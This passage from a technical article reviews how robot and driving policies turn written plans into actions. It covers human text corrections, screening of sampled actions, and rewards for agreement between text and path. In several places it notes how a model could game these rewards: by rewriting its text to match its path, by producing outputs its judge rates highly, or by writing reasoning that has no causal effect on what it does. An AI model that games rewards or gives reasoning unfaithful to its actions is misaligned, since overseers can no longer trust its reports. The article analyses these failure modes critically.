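|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instruction | 12.5% | 41.6% | 29.2% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
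| With a point | 33.3% | 47.9% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| With a box | 54.1% | 70.8% | 45.8% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

Boxes helped most with unfamiliar objects, where the policy's main task is to identify which object to take. Points worked better when similar objects were close together, because a box can also enclose part of a neighbouring object. With objects in other colours, boxes did slightly worse than words alone, but judging from the percentages, the difference seems to be one trial in 24.

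The points and boxes came from the simulator, which has the exact position of everything in the scene, whereas people click less accurately. Ling and colleagues added random errors to the marks in the training data to prepare the policy for this, but these success rates don't measure how well it handles marks from real users. In their tests on a physical arm, points helped most with unfamiliar targets and with picking one of several identical objects.

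Drawing a path helped much less. On tasks that required avoiding an obstacle or following a particular route, it raised success from 27.8% to 30.5%, which would fit 10 and 11 successes in 36 trials. This was also a poor test of the idea, because the software drew a straight line from the gripper to the middle of the target's box, and a straight line can't show a route around an obstacle. A curved path drawn by a person might help more. All these marks are two-dimensional, so they can't specify how high above the table the gripper should pass.

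### How long the edit should hold

A correction has to last long enough for the policy to get past its mistake, but end before the corrected text becomes wrong. Zawalski and colleagues held the corrected text for five steps. If the policy doesn't have to write anything during those steps, they probably take less than two seconds, since a similar policy without text takes 3 to 4 actions a second. That is long enough to open the gripper, but hardly long enough to carry a mushroom across a table. The policy then writes its own text again, and it may again label the hammer "screwdriver" unless the arm has moved far enough to give it a clearer view.

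RT-H sets no fixed limit on how long a correction lasts. While correction mode is on, the software regularly prompts the operator to type a new phrase, keep the current one or return control to the policy. This suits motion phrases, because how long each one should apply depends on the distance left to cover, but it requires the operator's full attention.

Hi Robot lets the user signal that a remark has been dealt with, and the robot then returns to its previous command. This works for a request with a clear end, such as fetching one more item, but "leave it alone" has no clear end. If the previous command was to clear the table, the robot could go back to the dish it was told to leave. The user would do better to change the overall instruction.

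How long a correction should stay in place therefore depends on its level. A corrected motion should stay until the arm is in position, and a corrected subtask until the robot has completed it. A corrected plan can stay for the rest of the task, but a corrected object location is valid only until the object or the camera moves.

### Training on the corrections

Operators don't want to make the same correction every day. If the software records the camera image and the words the operator chose, developers can train the policy to choose those words itself.

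RT-H needs this training only for choosing phrases. When a person supplies a better phrase $z^*$, the action comes from the policy's acting factor, $\pi(a \mid o, g, z^*)$. If the robot then succeeds, that factor can evidently turn $z^*$ into a suitable movement. The fault was in the writing factor, $\pi(z \mid o, g)$, which gave $z^*$ too low a probability. Training therefore only has to reduce

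$$-\log \pi(z^* \mid o, g)$$

on the images where the person intervened. Learning a different phrase is also a smaller change than learning new values for every part of the motor command.

The same network produces both the phrases and the actions, so training it on phrases could still disturb its actions. Belkhale and colleagues therefore mixed the corrections with the original data. Corrections made up 4% of the training examples, and general image and text data made up 50%. The other 46% came from the original robot demonstrations, split equally between phrases and actions. The demonstration set was about 300 times larger than the set of corrections, so each correction appeared in training roughly 50 times as often as a comparable demonstration.

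The researchers collected 30 corrected episodes for each of the eight tasks and discarded those that failed. For comparison, they collected the same number of episodes with RT-2, which a person corrected by steering the robot with virtual-reality equipment.

| Policy | What it learned from the corrections | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H | Phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H | Phrases and the actions that followed | 40% | about 49% |
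| RT-2 | Movements steered by a person | 25% | 13% |

The middle row supports the decision to retrain only the phrases. The actions in the corrected episodes came from RT-H itself, and some were poor. When the policy also learned from these actions, it barely moved after grasping the lid of the pistachio jar, because the recorded movements at that point were very small.

The last row is weaker evidence against teleoperation than it looks, because the two methods started from different policies. A correction is useful only if it addresses a mistake the policy makes, so the researchers had to collect one set while RT-H was running and the other while RT-2 was running. They acknowledge this and compare the changes in success instead of the final rates, but the starting policy can affect the change too. RT-2 had failed every trial on four of the eight tasks, so people probably had to steer it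 through long stretches, while RT-H's operators may have changed only a few phrases. Thirty episodes could be enough to correct RT-H but far too few for RT-2.

Belkhale and colleagues suggest that RT-2 also declined because they did only one round of corrections and because people steer the arm in ways that differ from the original training data. With 80 trials per policy, the drop is also only about twice its standard error. A fairer test would collect both kinds of correction on RT-H and include a third version trained on 30 additional ordinary demonstrations per task. Without that test, the experiment shows that phrase corrections can improve a policy considerably with little data, but not that correcting a policy with language generally works better than correcting it by teleoperation.

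*Yell At Your Robot* uses the same principle with a wider range of commands. After each session, Shi, Hu and colleagues can train the policy that chooses commands on the original data and the spoken corrections together, leaving the policy that moves the arms unchanged. The robot's three long tasks were packing three items into a zip-lock bag, preparing a bag of trail mix, and cleaning sweets off a plate. Live corrections raised success from 15% to 50%. After training on the corrections, the robot kept most of that gain, reaching 45% without anyone speaking.

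Small corrections have large effects on tasks this long. In a hypothetical ten-step task, raising the success rate of each step from 83% to 93% raises the success rate of the whole task from about 15% to about 50%. Even with a person helping, half of the robot's actual attempts failed, probably because the arms couldn't always carry out the instructions they were given. If so, training the other policy on more instructions would help little.

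Corrections are only useful if the policy that moves the arms understands them, so Shi, Hu and colleagues train it on demonstrations that include corrections. The people recording the demonstrations name each skill into a microphone just before they steer the robot through it. They press one foot pedal when they announce a normal step and another when they announce a correction. The software then deletes the segment before each correction, because that segment probably contains a mistake, and the robot should learn to recover without learning to make the mistake. The researchers also watched the trained robot for moments when they wished they could tell it something, and recorded demonstrations of those commands.

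Hi Robot uses a vision-language model to invent its examples of user interruptions. People steer the robot through complete tasks, and the researchers divide the recordings into skills that last one to three seconds, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The vision-language model receives the images and the skill, and writes something a user might have said just before, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?", along with a spoken reply. The model that chooses commands then learns to predict the skill from the images and the invented remark. Inventing the remarks produces far more variety than people would record. Shi, Ichter and colleagues point out that *Yell At Your Robot* is limited to one overall prompt and to the corrections in its human-written data.

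The researchers report that Hi Robot matched users' intentions better and completed tasks more successfully than both a general-purpose model giving the commands and a single policy without a separate command model. The tests covered clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries. The invented remarks accompany demonstrations without deliberate mistakes, so the robot may get little practice with remarks like "you have to get lower, otherwise you'll keep missing", which people make when something has already gone wrong. The small corrective movements that the researchers extract from the recordings should help somewhat.

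### When to take over or stop

Text corrections can fail even when the person chooses the right words. Belkhale and colleagues describe an operator who tells RT-H to move its arm left over a bowl, but the arm goes too far. The operator can then tell it to move right, but it may overshoot in that direction too. Belkhale and colleagues note that this can make corrections slower than teleoperation. Overshooting is rare on familiar tasks but becomes more likely as tasks differ from the training data, which is also where operators most need to intervene.

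An operator's correction may be too coarse. "Move arm left" doesn't specify a distance or speed, and adding "a little" helps only if the policy has learned what that means. The operator may also misjudge the direction because of the camera angle, as the people who labelled RT-H's recordings did. The meaning of "towards me" depends on where the speaker is standing.

Sometimes the policy gets stuck on one phrase. RT-H occasionally closed its gripper and then kept predicting "close gripper", probably because the images before and after closing look so similar. Training on corrections made this worse in one task. The robot learned to grasp a packet of oatmeal reliably, but then held it and kept trying to close the gripper. This was the only one of the eight tasks on which success fell. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the corrections contained this phrase too often, and suggest adding "move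 arm up" as the next correction. The fault was easy to find because the repeated phrase appeared in the text.

The original instruction can also weaken the effect of an edit. When Trinh and colleagues gave DeepThinkVLA a wrong instruction, supplying the correct text reversed only a little over half of the drop in success. An operator who changes the goal should therefore change both the instruction and the plan.

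Teleoperation is the better choice when the remaining error is too small for any phrase to describe, as when a lid sits slightly crooked on its thread. It is also better when the robot has responded wrongly to two correct phrases in a row, since a third is unlikely to do better. In both cases, the person steering the arm only needs to finish the current job. RT-2's poor result after training on teleoperated corrections concerns what the policy learned afterwards, so it doesn't count against this use.

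If the arm could hurt someone or break something before a correction takes effect, the operator should stop it with a separate control that cuts off the motor commands. The stop must not depend on the text. In the training labels of Zawalski and colleagues, "stop" also covers slow movements, so a policy given that word may keep the arm moving slowly. The corrected text would also expire after five steps.

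## Making the actions follow the text more reliably

When a policy writes a correct plan and then does something else, a developer can screen its actions while the robot runs or change how the policy learns to act. Screening rejects actions whose outcome doesn't match the text, without changing the policy. Training is meant to make such actions rarer.

### Trying out actions before executing them

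Wu and colleagues built a screening method called SEAL for their LIBERO policy, which usually wrote correct plans but often failed to carry them out. The policy is a version of π0 that switches between writing and acting, as OneTwoVLA does. SEAL checks one subtask at a time:

1. The policy writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the soup can".
2. The software runs K = 10 copies of the simulated scene. In each copy the policy samples its own sequence of actions, and the sequence ends when the policy is ready to write again. The sequences differ because each starts from different random noise.
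3. As soon as a sequence ends, the software sends the subtask to GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, with an image from the start of the task and two images of the outcome. GPT-4o answers whether the robot has achieved the subtask.
4. The robot executes the first sequence that passes. The software then sets all ten copies to the resulting state, and the policy goes on to the next subtask.

The table shows success rates for policies trained on the largest of three datasets, with 50 trials per task.

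| Test | π0, no text | Text, no screening | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

On familiar tasks, SEAL reached 94–97% across the three training datasets. An earlier screening method, which scores short chunks of actions with a learned value function, reached 87% on familiar tasks and 16% on new combinations when trained on the largest dataset. On new combinations, SEAL scored 15 points higher than the same policy without screening, so the gain comes from the screening.

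That lead varied with the training data. With the smallest dataset, SEAL did slightly worse than the unscreened policy on new combinations, at 16% against 18%. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on more tasks makes a policy's actions more varied, which leads to more mistakes without screening but makes it more likely that one of the ten sequences is good. The test tasks also changed with the dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

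### What screening depends on

Screening can only choose among the actions that the policy samples. If each sequence succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each sample independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 94% for $p = 0.25$, but only about 10% for $p = 0.01$. The results for single tasks show the same contrast. SEAL raised the success rate for putting cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket from 30% to 82%, but for milk and tomato sauce only from 2% to 4%.

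The judge also makes mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, and it did worse when one object hid another. Suppose it passes a share $t$ of the successful sequences and a share $f$ of the failed ones. A sequence that passes is then a real success with probability

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

If a judge passes good sequences with probability $t = 0.9$ and bad ones with probability $f = 0.1$, then 90% of the sequences it passes are good when half of all sampled sequences succeed, but only 32% are good when one in twenty succeeds. The judge's approval is therefore least reliable where the policy is weakest. Sampling more sequences doesn't solve this, because the judge can also pass the additional bad ones.

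Wu and colleagues tested SEAL only in simulation, where the predicted outcome is exact because the copies run on the same simulator. A physical robot would need a digital replica of its surroundings or a learned model of how they will change, and either could be wrong. The robot would also have to wait before each subtask, because it can't start until one sequence has passed, and each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds.

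SEAL doesn't help if the plan is wrong, because the judge checks only whether the outcome matches the text, not whether the text suits the task. If the instruction is to fetch soup and the policy writes "pick up the cream cheese", SEAL rejects any sequence that happens to fetch the soup. In the earlier invented log of 100 subtasks, the robot succeeded 74 times. Perfect screening would turn the 15 failures with correct text into successes and the 4 lucky successes with wrong text into failures, for a total of 85 successes.

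Karnik and colleagues' method, TRUST, aims to improve the text instead. While the policy is writing, a second model estimates how likely the finished text is to be correct. When the estimate is low, TRUST shifts the choice among the ten most likely next tokens towards those more likely to lead to a correct text. For the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0% and reduced the collision rate by 30.4% on a set of difficult simulated drives. For DeepThinkVLA, it raised the share of correct statements about what the gripper holds from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the robot's success rate hardly changed.

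SEAL increases agreement between text and outcome. It could also let the text influence what the robot does when the text has no effect on the policy's samples. For example, a policy might reach for the soup in half of its samples and for the butter in the other half, whatever it has written. Changing "soup" to "butter" in the text wouldn't affect the samples, but it would change which of them pass SEAL's check, so the robot would fetch the butter. Wu and colleagues didn't test such edits.

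### Rewarding a match between words and path

Developers of driving models have tried to build agreement into the policy itself. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained its driving model of that name with reinforcement learning. The model produces several texts and paths for the same scene, and each attempt earns three rewards:

- A large reasoning model scores the text from 0 to 5 by how well its manoeuvre and its reasons match a reference text.
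- A program gives 1 point if the text and the path are consistent, and 0 otherwise.
- A third score covers the path alone: its distance from the human driver's path, collisions, and sudden changes in acceleration.

To calculate the consistency reward, the program converts the path into basic movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text. The path and the text have to match in both speed and steering. Text in which the program recognises no manoeuvre earns 0. NVIDIA's summary of *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning increased consistency by 37% and text quality by 45%.

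This reward targets agreement between the text and the path, so a model that announces a stop and drives on can earn it either by stopping or by announcing that it will drive on. The other two rewards discourage a bad choice, but none of the three measures whether the text caused the path. The model's action expert also draws on the hidden states for the camera images and the car's own motion, so it can still bypass the text.

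Foutter and colleagues examined how reinforcement learning affected the text that Alpamayo models write. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared a model's texts from before and after this training, and judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately calculated which version of the model produced a path closer to the human driver's.

The trained version's sideways error fell most reliably where its text was better. But its paths also tended to improve where both texts misdescribed the scene, and even where the older text was better. Its error along the direction of travel fell whether or not the text fitted the scene, as long as the two texts were similar. The 200 scenes are split into six categories, so some comparisons rest on few cases. The results show that a path can improve without better text. The text may still affect the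 path, because the model may have become better at turning the same text into a path.

Foutter and colleagues therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Some training methods reward only the first. *RoboAlign* (2026) has a model write its reasoning and then generate action tokens, and gives it the reward

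$$r = \frac{r_f + r_a}{2}.$$

Here $r_f$ is 1 if the text has the right format, and $r_a$ measures how much of the correct token sequence the model reproduces, counting from the beginning. If the first six of ten tokens are right and the format is correct, the reward is 0.8. As in DeepThinkVLA's reinforcement learning, a false sentence can earn a reward if it leads to a good action.

### Five checks as a reward

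Foutter and colleagues wanted a reward for the whole chain of reasoning. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre from a fixed list, such as "yield" with "lane keeping". It then generates a path of 24 points covering six seconds. They check five pairs of these items for consistency. Comparing the justification with the path catches cases that the other checks miss. For example, a path can fit "lane keeping" perfectly even though the car doesn't slow down for a cyclist, as the justification says it should.

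They trained a critic to make these checks and named it Pinocchio:

1. They collected 40,000 examples in equal parts from four sources: texts written by Gemini, the driving model's own outputs, examples with one part swapped for another scene's, and examples into which Gemini had inserted a subtle contradiction.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled every pair as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 examples, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the check.
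3. They trained a smaller vision-language model on these labels. On new examples, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent pairs) was between 78% and 94% for the five checks.

The driving model then earned the reward

$$r = -\text{path error} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \log c_k + r_{\text{format}},$$

where $c_k$ is the critic's probability that pair $k$ is consistent. The logarithm makes a single contradiction expensive. Five probabilities of 0.9 add up to a penalty of about 0.5, but if one of them falls to 0.1, the penalty rises to about 2.7.

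The researchers trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. The table gives the share of outputs that passed each check. The third column shows results for a version whose reward came from a separate model that compared the version's output with a reference, much as in Alpamayo-R1.

| Check | Before reinforcement learning | Path reward only | Comparison with a reference | Pinocchio |
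|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

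The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are the differences in percentage points between Pinocchio and the two middle columns in the row for all five checks. Pinocchio's path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. Pinocchio helped most with the two checks that involve the path. It did worse than the comparison with a reference on the first two checks, where the critic is also least accurate. The second check may not measure what its name suggests, because Gemini's labelling instructions were to compare the justification with the image and ignore the description.

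Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final test, so the driving model may have learned partly to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. As with Alpamayo-R1, the driving model could also have raised its score by changing its text to match the path.

In a further test, Gemini added a hazard to 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire, a car driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. It then judged whether each model's text and path responded to the hazard and were consistent with each other. The model trained with Pinocchio passed in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6%). The claim that the Pinocchio model was 1.6 times as responsive is based on this difference, which could easily be chance. The test also can't show that the text causes the path, because a cyclist added to the image can change the two separately.

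### A policy that passes every check

The five checks stand in for a stricter condition. Write $o$ for the observation, $z_1$ for the description, $z_2$ for the justification, $z_3$ for the manoeuvre and $a$ for the path. Foutter and colleagues' ideal policy has the form

$$\pi(a, z_1, z_2, z_3 \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3).$$

The image enters only in the first factor, so it can affect the path only through the text, as mechanistic faithfulness requires.

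Let $R_k$ be 1 if a perfect judge finds pair $k$ consistent and 0 otherwise. Their proposition is that every mechanistically faithful policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{5} R_k\Big] = 1,$$

which means that all of its outputs pass all five checks. The argument is that each stage draws its information only from the stage before, so the content of any later stage must be traceable to the earlier ones. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient. The following policy is a counterexample:

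1. It computes a safe path from the camera image alone, $a = f(o)$.
2. It describes the scene correctly, finds the manoeuvre that fits the path, and composes a sensible justification.
3. It outputs the text first and the path second.

Every check passes, because the text is true of both the scene and the path. But if "lane keeping" is replaced with "turn right", the car still stays in its lane, since $f(o)$ doesn't take the text as input. A real network wouldn't have to work in this order. One part could select a manoeuvre for the text while another part selects the same manoeuvre for the path. A critic given only finished outputs can't distinguish such a policy from a faithful one.

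The other half of the proposition is also weaker in practice. It holds if "consistent" means that information can be traced from one stage to the next, but Gemini checked whether the text was true and whether the path matched what the text meant. A robot that takes its target from a mislabelled box would therefore fail the check of the text against the image, even though the text determines its action.

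Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward based on interventions. It compares how probable the model's path $a$ is after its own text $z$ with how probable the same path is after five texts $\tilde z_j$ that call for other manoeuvres:

$$r = \tanh\Big(10\,\Big[p(a \mid o, z) - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} p(a \mid o, \tilde z_j)\Big]\Big).$$

This reward targets causal dependence, but only 43.9% of outputs passed all five checks, hardly more than the 43.4% with the path reward alone. The researchers didn't replace the text in the finished models to see whether the paths changed to match, so it's unclear whether the reward made the paths depend on the text. The model can also earn the reward without learning to follow the new text, because a foreign text that merely confuses the model also makes the original path less probable. A better reward would also require the path to turn right after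 text that calls for a right turn, which a program like the one in *Alpamayo-R1* could check.

### The cost of acting on text alone

A developer could rule out the bypass by giving the action generator only the text, as in the ideal policy. The fixed list in Foutter and colleagues' model has 7 manoeuvres for speed and 11 for steering, or 77 combinations. A generator that received only "stop" and "lane keeping" would have to use the same distribution of paths at every red light. If the stop line were 10 metres away in half of the scenes and 30 metres away in the other half, a generator that aimed for 20 metres would miss by 10 metres every time.

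In terms of entropy, the information lost by hiding the image is

$$I(a; o \mid z) = H(a \mid z) - H(a \mid z, o),$$

where $z$ is the text that the generator receives. The loss is zero only if the text contains everything in the image that matters for the movement. More detailed text reduces the loss but is harder for the policy to write. The problem is worse for a robot arm, where a grasp can fail by a few millimetres. Foutter and colleagues' own model still uses the image when it generates the path, so it doesn't meet the strict condition either.

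The image also protects against wrong text. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for a car that filled its lane even when its text falsely said the road was clear, and a generator without the image would probably have hit that car. Making the actions follow the text more strictly means that more of the errors in the text lead to wrong actions.

A weaker condition would avoid much of this cost. The text could settle what the robot does while the image settles how. If $M(a)$ is the manoeuvre that a path carries out, the condition would be

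$$p(M(a) \mid z, o) = p(M(a) \mid z),$$

with no restriction on the exact path. For a robot arm, $M(a)$ could be the object that the gripper approaches. A fixed list of manoeuvres makes this testable, because someone can insert each alternative that the scene allows and have a program classify the resulting path. Even then, a designer would probably want an exception for emergencies, so that the car brakes for a pedestrian whom its text has missed.

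### Rewarding an arm for the movement it announced

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, trained a robot arm to follow much more specific text. Their method is called CoRAct. In simulation, the policy writes numbers for the gripper's next movement and rotation, whether it will open or close, and the point in the camera image where it should end up. An action expert then generates a chunk of eight actions by flow matching, and CoRAct trains a small network to choose the random noise it starts from:

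1. For a recorded scene and its labelled text, the network samples eight noises, and the action expert turns them into eight chunks.
2. One reward compares the movement in each chunk with the movement in the text.
3. An image generator predicts what the camera would show after each chunk. It doesn't receive the text. A detector locates the gripper in the predicted image, and a second reward rises as the gripper gets closer to the point in the text.
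4. Training makes the noises behind the better chunks more likely.

SEAL also samples several actions and compares their outcomes with the text, but it does so while the robot is running. CoRAct does this during training, so the finished policy needs only one sample per chunk. The rest of the policy, including the part that writes the text, stays fixed, so any increase in agreement must come from changes in the actions. Alpamayo-R1 could also increase agreement by changing its text.

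CoRAct's training reduced the average gap between the stated and the actual movement from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres, and the gripper's state matched the text in 91.8% of cases, up from 69.8%. But the text in the training data comes from the recorded movement, so rewarding the policy for following the text also rewards it for copying the demonstrator, and some of the improvement may be better imitation. Success rates rose less. On the VLABench tasks, the policy succeeded in 39.2% of trials without text, 47.5% with text and 51.8% after CoRAct's training. On RoboCasa, another set of simulated tasks, the figures were 68.6%, 73.5% and 75.5%. With about 500 trials per figure, the increase after CoRAct's training could be due to chance on both sets of tasks.

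Zhang and colleagues also had an outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, correct the policy's text during two of the VLABench tasks. This comes closer to testing whether the actions causally depend on the text.

| Task | Training to follow the text | Own text | Corrected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a flower | No | 24% | 52% |
| Insert a flower | Yes | 26% | 66% |
| Place a chemistry tube | No | 22% | 40% |
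| Place a chemistry tube | Yes | 30% | 52% |

Correcting the text helped in every row, so the text evidently affects this policy's actions, even without the extra training. The training added 12 to 14 points when the text was corrected and 2 to 8 points when it wasn't. The larger gain with corrected text suggests that the training made the arm follow its text more closely, though two tasks are too few to be sure.

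The corrected text contained only movements, so GPT-5.6 Sol was close to steering the arm itself. "Move left and close the gripper" is easier to follow than "pick up the tool next to the sink", which leaves the policy to find the tool and plan the movement. Zhang and colleagues leave rewards for subgoals and long plans to future work. Subgoals and plans are harder to score because no simple measurement of the arm's position shows whether the arm is carrying them out.
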